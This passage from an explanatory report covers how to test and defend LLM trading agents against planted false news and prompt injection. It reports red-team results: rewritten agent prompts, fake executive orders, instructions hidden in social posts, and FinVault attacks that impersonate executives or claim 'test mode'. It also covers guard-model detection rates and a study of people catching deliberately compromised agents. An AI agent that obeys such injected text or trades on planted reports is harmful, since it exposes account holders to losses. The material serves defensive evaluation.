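5. Add each attack to the raw feed as an ordinary item, with no warning label and with a source, time and position that an attacker could achieve.
6. In separate runs, add a neutral item of the same length.
7. In separate runs, add a true breaking report of the same form as the attack, with its original source and time.
8. Record the action, the number of shares and any delay.
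9. Repeat the test with the defences at several levels of strictness, and compare defences at settings that hold back the same share of true reports.

The attack has to enter at the raw feed so that the test also covers the cleaning and source checks. A warning label could make a model look more resistant than it is, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Repeated runs show which differences are too small to interpret. Na and colleagues reran 31 of their GPT-4.1 set-ups three times on the same 50 stock-days, with the temperature at 0. Attack success rates differed by an average of 4.2 percentage points between repetitions, so a defence that lowers the rate by three points in a single run may have had no effect. Ten repetitions on one stock-day can't replace tests on ten stock-days, because they don't measure how results vary from one stock-day to another.

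True breaking news is the hardest material to collect. The operator can look for events that later proved real, such as plant closures, arrests and takeovers, and replay the first unconfirmed report of each. A false positive is a true report that changes the undefended agent's decision but not the defended agent's. If 80 true reports change the undefended agent's decision and the defended agent ignores eight of them, the false-positive rate is 10%. If the defended agent makes the trade an hour later, after confirmation, the operator should count that as a delay and record the change in price as its cost.

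The sample of true reports needs to be reasonably large, because a defence that holds back none of 100 could still have a real false-positive rate of about 3%.

The agent's returns are a poor way to detect false positives. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, removed all the headlines from two agents' inputs in 18 paired runs, and their returns changed by an average of only −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). A defence that blocked every news item would have passed a test based on returns alone. A run without news is still worth including, because an agent that does equally well without it has little to lose from a strict defence.

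### Comparing two defences

Suppose an operator tests two defences. A source scorer holds back reports from publishers with low trust scores, and a sceptical model holds back reports it rates as likely to be false. The operator can tighten the threshold for each. Without either defence, 60% of attacks succeed.

| True reports held back | Attacks that succeed with the source scorer | Attacks that succeed with the sceptical model |
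|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% | 42% |
| 10% | 24% | 27% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |

Plotting attack success against the false-positive rate turns each column into a trade-off curve, and a lower curve is better at any given false-positive rate. The sceptical model's developer could advertise a 12% attack success rate against the source scorer's 30%, but those figures come from different settings. The source scorer is clearly better if the operator will accept holding back only 5% of true reports. The curves cross at a false-positive rate between 10% and 20%.

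The best setting depends on how common false reports are and how much a delay costs. Suppose each successful attack loses $2 a share, as in the earlier Tarnbrook examples, and holding back a true report costs a slow agent 10 cents a share. If 1% of 1,000 reports are false, attacks cost a total of $12 a share with no defence. With the source scorer at 2%, attacks and delays together cost about $10. If 10% of reports are false, the best setting in the table is the sceptical model at 20%, which cuts the total from $120 to $42.

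The fast agent loses $1.50 a share on each true report it misses, so when 1% of reports are false, even the mildest setting costs more than it saves. The total cost rises from $12 to about $38.

### One set of decisions, several success rates

Published success rates also depend on which changes count and which days enter the denominator. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to sell and plants a report on each of ten days:

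| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Buy | Buy | Buy | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| With planted text | Sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Hold | Sell | Buy | Sell | Hold | Sell |

The same ten decisions give at least four answers:

- Any change of decision: 6 of 10 days, or 60%.
- A change to "sell", out of all days: 3 of 10, or 30%.
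- A change to "sell", out of the seven days when the agent was not already selling: 3 of 7, or 43%.
- The change in how often the agent sells: from three days to five, or 20 percentage points.

Wang and Saxena's measure gives 60% here, and Na and colleagues' gives 43%. Excluding days when the agent already favours the target is sensible, but it can leave very few days to test. For example, one of Na and colleagues' attacks had a 100% success rate on Microsoft, based on three days.

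Counting only switches to the attacker's target action also hides switches away from it. In one of Na and colleagues' tests with Qwen3, the attacker tampered with the market analyst's prompt to make a team buy. Under the revision arrangement, the attack succeeded on 40% of the eligible days, but the team bought less often overall because the tampering also cancelled purchases the team would otherwise have made. A report should therefore include the full table of baseline and attacked actions so that readers can compute any of these rates.

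### Why changed decisions are a poor guide to loss

A changed decision may not change what the account owns. If an agent has already put all its money into a stock, a false report that changes "hold" to "buy" has no effect. Na and colleagues measured the effect of changed decisions in a simulated $100,000 account that could be either fully invested in one asset or held in cash. They changed one day's decision at a time and recalculated the account's final value.

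| Attack | Decisions changed to the target | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten researcher prompt | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Fake executive order to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Instructions added to social posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Rewritten trader prompt | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager changed 97.2% of decisions, but its median effect was zero. The rewritten researcher prompt changed about half as many decisions and cost more on average. The zero median is partly due to the all-or-nothing account, since an agent that adjusts its position gradually would have fewer trades with no effect. The calculation also keeps every later decision unchanged, so it misses any later mistakes the first one causes.

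Sustained attacks did more damage. When false news pushed the GPT-4.1 teams to buy throughout the three months, the voting team's lead over holding the assets fell from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3, and the central-agent team's lead fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Across the four team arrangements, those with higher attack success rates lost more. This pattern did not hold for instructions hidden in social posts, where the revision team had the lowest attack success rate but the second-largest loss.

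Wang and Saxena ran a similar test in their October 2026 paper, with the single agent trading six stocks over two months. It had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. One planted item made little difference to the final balance. Repeated items gave the attacker control over the direction of trading, but the market decided whether the agent gained or lost:

| Stock | Repeated false good news | Repeated false arrest reports |
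|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The figures compare the agent's final balance under attack with its final balance without an attack. Most of these stocks were rising, so an agent that an attacker forced to buy usually made money. Micron accounts for much of the average gain, which falls to $590 without it. The false good news also increased the largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. A test that measured only profit would miss this and rate the attacked agent above the unattacked one.

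A better measure is how much money the attacker could direct into a stock, and how much that position would lose in a bad market. Each false buy report led this agent to hold $16,000 to $17,000 of stock. If the price fell 10%, the loss would be about $1,600. If an order limit kept the agent from buying more than 60 Tarnbrook shares at $40 on a false report, the same fall would cost $240.

Both backtests probably understate the loss from a convincing hoax, because they use historical prices that don't react to the planted report. A real hoax can lower the price before the agent sells, as in the Emulex case, and the agent then misses the recovery. An operator could add the price path of a past hoax to some test days to include this loss.

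### The October 2026 test harness

Wang and Saxena also describe a test harness, a program that tests every defence on the same attacks and feed. It places each defence in front of their GPT-4o-mini agent, replays the planted texts and reports attack success, the false-positive rate and the curve relating the two. A defence may use the agent's market data, compare sources or cap the size of a trade. The harness is a good basis for comparing defences, since most earlier studies report attack success at a single setting.

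The harness's main weakness is that it measures false positives on the 150 control runs, which contain only each stock's ordinary news. A filter that deleted every report of an executive's arrest could score 0% if that day's genuine news contained no such report. Wang and Saxena also measured the near-zero rate for their aggregator team without any true breaking news, so it doesn't show that the team would act on a real arrest.

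The two reference results also come from different tests. The undefended agent's 61.7% attack success rate comes from the main benchmark, which counts changes in quantity as well as changes of action. The aggregator team's 9.5% comes from the smaller test of agent teams, which counts only changes of action. The undefended agent's rate on that test was 75%. Anyone comparing a new defence with both figures should therefore run it on both tests.

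The harness includes an example defence with three parts: a filter for suspicious wording, a trust score based on other evidence and a cap on trades that depends on the score. Wang and Saxena report no results for this defence. Their planted texts are fixed, so an operator would need to add attacks written for the particular defence. With those attacks and a set of true breaking reports, the harness would cover most of the procedure above.

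### What FinVault tests

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests financial agents that can change records and approve transactions. It simulates 31 workplaces, such as a loan desk and a department that reviews international payments, each with tools connected to a database. Together, the workplaces contain 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. An attacker might try to get a loan approved above the customer's limit. The software determines whether an attack succeeded from the agent's actions and the resulting records, which are stronger evidence than a written answer.

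The benchmark applies eight attack methods to each weakness, for 856 attacks, and adds 107 legitimate requests. Without an added defence, the average attack success rate ranged from 50.0% on Qwen3-Max to 6.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Here too, the ranking depends on the measure. The average was slightly higher on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Haiku, at 7.4%, but at least one attack worked on 20.6% of the weaknesses for Sonnet, compared with 26.2% for Haiku. The second measure matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

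Yang and colleagues then tested three guard models, which classify a conversation as safe or unsafe:

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks, so it did worse than flagging at random. Yang and colleagues consider Llama Guard 4 the most practical of the three, but its false-positive rate is much higher than GPT-OSS-Safeguard's. If Llama Guard 4 checked only a random 41% of requests, to bring the two false-positive rates close together, it would flag about 12% of legitimate requests and detect about 25% of attacks, slightly more than GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 22%. With only 107 legitimate requests, that difference is too small to choose between them.

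These are detection rates. They don't measure how many attacks would succeed with a guard in place, because some of the attacks a guard missed would have failed against the agent anyway.

FinVault also tests a different situation from trading on news. Its attacks arrive as user requests, while a trading agent's attacker usually plants text in a feed. The attacks use methods such as impersonating an executive or claiming that the system is in test mode, and none is a false market report. The scenarios include investment advice, writing trading strategies and bond trading, but the benchmark does not measure whether a headline changes an order. It also counts every successful attack equally, regardless of the money involved.

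The results by business area need particular caution because the paper's list of scenarios places a securities adviser and insurance-claim review under credit, and a review of international payments under securities. If the list is correct, the reported rate for "securities" is weak evidence about securities tasks.

A trading operator can still use FinVault's method of checking records after each attack and pairing every weakness with a legitimate request. *FinHarness* (2026), a later defence study, runs 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault once each, so one case changes the rate for its group by almost a percentage point.

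### How a test can mislead

A model may have memorized what happened during the test period. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker and the dates of an earnings announcement. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share price 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of the time for later ones. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff when given company names, and almost nothing when Wang hid them. After the cutoff, the agent lost money when given the names. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites a finding by Benhenda that models can recite S&P 500 prices from before their cutoff.

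Neither of these studies planted false news, but the same memory could distort a security test. A model trained on news of a company's good quarter might reject a false profit warning about that quarter, even though a similar warning about events after its training data ends would fool it. Gemini's apparent recognition of the 2013 AP hoax had a similar effect.

The operator can check whether the model remembers past prices by giving it only the ticker and date and asking what happened to the price. Hiding company names makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise a famous crash from the price pattern, and a defended agent's source checks can't look up a disguised company. Testing on a period after the model's training cutoff, as Na and colleagues did, is therefore better, but that period may be short. Wang had 75 announcements from after every model's cutoff, too few to detect a small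 effect.

Bad timestamps can give an agent information from the future even when the test covers a recent period. In Wang's benchmark study, a simple rule for trading on earnings headlines appeared to gain 0.32% per trade when the software matched news to prices by date. It lost 0.07% when the software released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from headlines published after the market closed. In a security test, the same mistake could show an agent a morning hoax together with that evening's denial, which would make the agent look cautious.

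Wang's software checks for such leaks by replacing all prices and news after a chosen date with random ones. If this changes the agent's input from before that date, later data has leaked into it. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen dates fell on days when the agent made a decision. With the software's usual dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

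A test in one kind of market covers only the positions agents hold in that market. In Wang's simulations of 2020, agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak and 14% at the March low. An agent fooled by false bad news has much less to sell when its account is mostly cash, so the same attack could look serious in February and harmless in March.

Testing on a small set of stocks can also mislead, because a few stocks on which the agent is easily swayed can dominate the average, as happened for injected instructions in Wang and Saxena's benchmark. Na and colleagues used Bitcoin and four very large companies, all with plenty of news coverage. Smaller companies have fewer genuine reports to contradict a false one, and moving their prices takes less money, so an operator who trades them should include them in the test.

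A test that replays only fixed attacks gives a best case, as the adaptive attacks on trained models and detectors showed.

Finally, many backtests let an agent trade any amount without moving the price. Wang's benchmark adds a cost equal to the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. Suppose Tarnbrook has a daily volatility of 2% and trades 300,000 shares a day. Selling 300 shares would cost an extra 0.06%, or about 2.5 cents a share. That is negligible for one account, but 400 agents each selling 300 shares would make up 40% of a day's volume. The benchmark caps orders at 1% of daily volume, so testing that case requires a simulated market like Wang and Saxena's.

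## Choosing defences for three kinds of trading agent

Every defence costs money, slows the agent or blocks some true news, so the right combination depends on what the agent does. This section compares a retail customer's agent that decides once each morning, an agent that trades within seconds or minutes of the news, and a fund's research agent whose orders a person approves. They differ mainly in how much they earn by trading early.

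### What an attack costs and what waiting costs

The same calculation works for all three:

cost = (chance of a planted item × success rate × position × adverse move) + cost of delayed or missed true news

In Wang and Saxena's two-month backtest, each false buy report led the agent to commit about 80% of its buying power. An agent that did this with a $100,000 account would lose $4,000 if the price then fell 5%. If code limited trades based on an unconfirmed claim to 10% of the account, the loss would be at most $500.

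The yearly cost also depends on these inputs, most of them assumed:

- **Chance of a planted item:** 0.4% per trading day, or about one a year (assumed).
- **Success rate:** 60%, close to the 62% that false news achieved against a single agent.
- **Adverse move:** 5%, the same as a $2 loss on a $40 Tarnbrook share (assumed).
- **True news:** ten reports a year that the agent would trade on before anyone had confirmed them (assumed).

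Attacks cost 1 × 60% × $4,000 = $2,400 a year without the cap and $300 with it. But the cap holds back $70,000 of each trade on a true report until confirmation arrives, by which time the price has moved.

| Agent | Price move missed while waiting (assumed) | Yearly cost without the cap | Yearly cost with the cap | Planted items a year above which the cap pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research agent | 0.1% | $2,400 | $1,000 | 0.3 |
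| Once-a-day retail agent | 0.25% | $2,400 | $2,050 | 0.8 |
| Fast agent with a small lead over the market | 0.5% | $2,400 | $3,800 | 1.7 |
| Fast agent with a large lead | 3.75% | $2,400 | $26,550 | 12.5 |

Both parts of the cost grow in proportion to the position, so the average cost is always lowest when the agent trades on unconfirmed claims either at full size or not at all. A 10% cap is a compromise for an operator who doesn't know the chance of an attack and wants to avoid a $4,000 loss.

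The chance that planted text reaches the agent is the least certain input. The documented losses through AI agents were crypto transfers, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens to stock-trading agents. The rate could also rise quickly, because generating a false item costs less than a cent by Wang and Saxena's estimate.

The 5% move is a stress assumption rather than a measured average. In the same backtest, a single planted item left the agent slightly better off on average, by $30 for false good news and $125 for false bad news. If the average adverse move were only 1%, the cap would pay for itself only if the once-a-day agent read about four or more planted items a year. In a thinly traded stock, a 20% move would cost the uncapped account $16,000.

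### Whether to read social feeds at all

The argument for excluding social feeds is that anyone can post to them and even professionals struggle to check posts in time. When a false tariff headline spread in April 2025, a CNBC presenter said on air that the team was still trying to find the source. Less than a minute later, the channel put the claim in a banner, according to CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). Reuters took more than two hours to withdraw its own alert.

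According to Wealth Professional, the person behind the Walter Bloomberg account told The Wall Street Journal that they had found nothing about the claim on the main newswires, but they posted it anyway. An agent reading the same posts would have had no better evidence.

But President Trump announced the real pause two days later on Truth Social, and the S&P 500 rose immediately. Barnes and Katanich (2025) reported in *US stocks surge after Donald Trump announces 90-day pause on tariffs* that the index was up 7.8% in afternoon trading. An agent that excluded all social feeds would have had to wait for another outlet to repeat the announcement.

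Excluding social feeds might not have kept out the false headline either, because Reuters also carried it. It is unclear whether the headline started on social media. PolitiFact found that the market began rising at 10:09, two minutes before the first X posts it identified, but the person behind Walter Bloomberg reported seeing the headline on X at 10:09.

Whether excluding social feeds saves money depends on the agent's speed. Suppose exclusion cuts planted items from one a year to one every five years, and three of the ten true reports appear on social feeds first. Without a cap, exclusion saves $1,920 a year in attack losses. Getting the three reports later costs the once-a-day agent 3 × $80,000 × 0.25% = $600, but it costs the fast agent with a large lead $9,000.

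An operator can keep much of the benefit by admitting posts only from a short list of official accounts, identified by account number. Posts from a hijacked official account would still get through, so every post should count as unconfirmed until a second source supports it. Code can also count the excluded posts without showing them to the model, and search filings and newswires if the number of posts about Tarnbrook jumps.

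### How well people catch a bad order

Requiring a person to approve each order is a limited safeguard because people miss many false reports, and more when they are rushed. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that participants judged 72.7% of headlines correctly without time pressure and 69.6% with it.

In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent current headlines, some with errors added by a language model, to 110 people's phones for two weeks. Limiting reading time to seven seconds raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and did not significantly change ratings of true ones. Participants had unlimited time to rate the headlines afterwards, so a long approval deadline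 may not help someone who has only skimmed the story.

Approvers must also resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases and greater reliance on the AI under time pressure. The time pressure came from a countdown, whereas an approver at a fund is more likely to face a long queue of orders.

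Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong when they were warned at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them. Alerts worked best when checking was easy, raising detection from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings.

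The comparison between warnings is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a convincing false report might not trigger it. Technical professionals did no better than other participants, but the study did not show whether this also holds for finance professionals.

The information on the approval screen seems to matter a lot. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half of the 960 requests broke a rule the user had set.

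| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Adding information accounted for most of the improvement. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Approvers at a fund would see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did, which could make them less alert.

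A false report is harder to catch than these requests were. The volunteers could compare each action with the user's rule, but selling Tarnbrook because of a false report of a plant closure breaks no rule. The approver therefore needs evidence about whether the plant closed.

### What an approver should see

For a proposed sale of 150 of the account's 300 Tarnbrook shares, the screen should show:

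- **The original item:** the full post, along with any text that the cleaning code removed, instead of the agent's summary.
- **The source:** the publisher, the account number, the time of publication and how the software verified them.
- **The second source:** a link to it, or a clear statement that the software found none.
- **The size of the change:** the holding falls from $12,000 to $6,000, or from 60% to 30% of the $20,000 account.
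- **The cost of a mistake:** about $300 if the report is false and the price recovers by $2.
- **The operator's rule:** the exact wording of the limit on unconfirmed claims.

One sentence above the buttons should combine these facts, such as "This order halves the Tarnbrook holding because of one anonymous post that no second source confirms." Hossain and colleagues recommend such a statement, with links to the supporting evidence. Code should take the order details from the order itself and require a new approval if they change. If nobody responds, the code should not send the order.

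Code should still enforce any rule it can check. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, one agent's completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0% when software blocked requests that it flagged as unsafe or could not verify. In the Tarnbrook example, code would cut the order to 60 shares, the limit for an unconfirmed claim, before the approver saw the order.

### The defences compared

| Defence | False news | Prompt injection | Hidden text | Delay | Cost in true news | Strength of evidence |
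|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text | No help | Removes hidden instructions only | Strong against known tricks | Under a second for a headline, up to a minute for a document | Very low | Good for known tricks |
| Fixed-form reader and other isolation | No help | Strong | Limits what hidden instructions can do | At least one more model call | Loses details and unlisted events | Good on office and banking tasks, untested on news trading |
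| Checking the publisher | Stops impostors, but not hijacked accounts | Keeps out strangers' text | Keeps out strangers' text | Usually seconds | Blocks unlisted publishers | Moderate, from forecasting tests |
| Waiting for a second source | Strong if the source is independent | Little help if the news itself is true | Little help if the news itself is true | Minutes to a day | High for fast agents, low for slow ones | Moderate, from past hoaxes and simulations |
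| A more resistant model | Inconsistent | Strong but incomplete | Varies by model | None to several seconds | Largely unmeasured | Good for injection, weak for false news |
| An aggregator over several analysts | Promising | Mixed | Untested | Several model calls | Unmeasured for surprising news | Weak, from small tests |
| Order limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | None, or minutes during a freeze | Smaller gains | Certain for order size, simulated for market effects |
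| Excluding open feeds | Removes posts, but not copies on newswires | Removes the easiest route | Removes the easiest route | None for the remaining feeds | Loses news that appears there first | Weak, from past cases |
| Human approval | Weak without a second source | Partial | Weak unless the screen shows the raw text | Half a minute or more | Approvers refused 8% to 14% of good requests in one test | Weak, with no test on trading |

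Cleaning web text, isolating it and limiting orders add at most a few seconds to most decisions, so all three agents can use them. The agents' operators face harder choices about feeds, source checks and unconfirmed claims.

### A retail agent that decides once a day

This agent should read a licensed newswire, the press releases of companies it follows, and company filings taken directly from EDGAR. It can drop social posts, forums and open web search, because important true news will usually reach the other feeds by the next morning. Before each order, code should check the publisher, trace the claim to its original source and get the current holdings from the broker.

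If a claim is still unconfirmed, the code should run the agent without it and check again the next day. The owner could also limit each stock to 20% of the account. A false report that passed every source check would then cost the owner $1,000 on a 5% move instead of $4,000. The account should hold only money the owner has set aside for the agent. It should have borrowing, short selling and options switched off, and trading should halt after a 3% loss.

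With the 20% limit, one planted item a year costs an average of $600 if the agent trades on unconfirmed claims. Waiting for confirmation of the ten true reports costs $500, so waiting is slightly better. If there is only one planted item every two years, attacks cost an average of $300 a year, and waiting costs $200 more than it saves. An owner might still accept that cost to avoid a bad loss.

The owner misses some early gains and any true story that never reaches the chosen feeds. At this pace, the owner can realistically approve every order, but should check the original item each time instead of relying on the agent's summary.

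### An agent that trades within seconds or minutes

A fast agent often has to act before a second source appears, so it should read only authenticated newswires, direct filing feeds and a few official accounts. Code can check the publisher and company identifier quickly, but a debate among several models would take too long.

Wang and Saxena suggest requiring stronger evidence for larger changes in position. An operator could start with these assumed limits and adjust them using past data:

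| Evidence available | Largest change, as a share of the account |
|---|---|
| An anonymous post | 0% |
| An official account with no second source | 10% |
| A newswire repeating another outlet | 10% |
| A newswire reporting its own named source | 40% |
| The company's own filing, or a notice on the responsible agency's site | 80% |

The agent can trade the permitted amount immediately and trade more if better evidence arrives. The limit on trades based on unconfirmed claims should cover the whole day, as in the Tarnbrook rules.

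If waiting costs 3.75% per true report, the 10% cap costs far more than one attack a year would. But few operators are likely to have such a large lead, because other traders can move prices before a language model finishes its answer. If the market has already absorbed most of the news and waiting costs only 0.5%, the cap pays for itself once there are about two planted items a year. Trading at full size on first reports could also attract more attacks.

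A price freeze conflicts with this strategy because genuine news also causes sharp moves. With a looser threshold, the agent would miss fewer trades, but it would still miss some of the largest ones. An operator who can't accept this should use smaller positions instead of removing the freeze.

### A fund's research agent with human approval

A research agent can read more widely because it has time to check what it finds. It can use forums and social posts as leads, as long as code labels them as unconfirmed and keeps them out of the case for an order until an analyst finds better evidence. Isolation matters more for this agent because it may also have access to internal documents and email. It should have no tool that sends orders, and the software that reads outside text should not be able to send messages.

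When a claim is unconfirmed, the analyst should check it with the company or another primary source before an order reaches the approver. The fund also needs position limits, a loss limit that halts trading, and a way to stop the agent immediately. It should check that these are in place, because a Wolters Kluwer survey cited by Wang and Saxena found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting protocols for AI models.

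Human review suits large accounts because its cost depends on the number of orders rather than their size. In a $10 million account with the same percentages, attacks would cost $240,000 a year without approval. If approvers let through 24.2% of the bad orders, as in the best version of Hossain and colleagues' test, that loss would fall to about $58,000. Review would add $15,000, assuming 15 minutes on each of 500 orders at $120 an hour.

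The approvers would also refuse good trades. At the 14.2% refusal rate in that test, they would reject an average of 1.4 of the ten true-news trades each year. Assuming each trade would have earned 1% on an $8 million position, the fund would lose about $114,000 in gains a year. A button that sends the order back for confirmation would reduce this cost. If waiting costs 0.1% of the position, delaying those trades would cost about $11,000, and the total would be roughly $84,000 instead of $187,000.

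A real fund would rarely put 80% of its money in one stock. Smaller positions would reduce the losses and missed gains, while the cost of review would stay the same. With review, the fund can't trade on news within minutes, and it has to limit how many orders each approver handles so that they have time to read the evidence.
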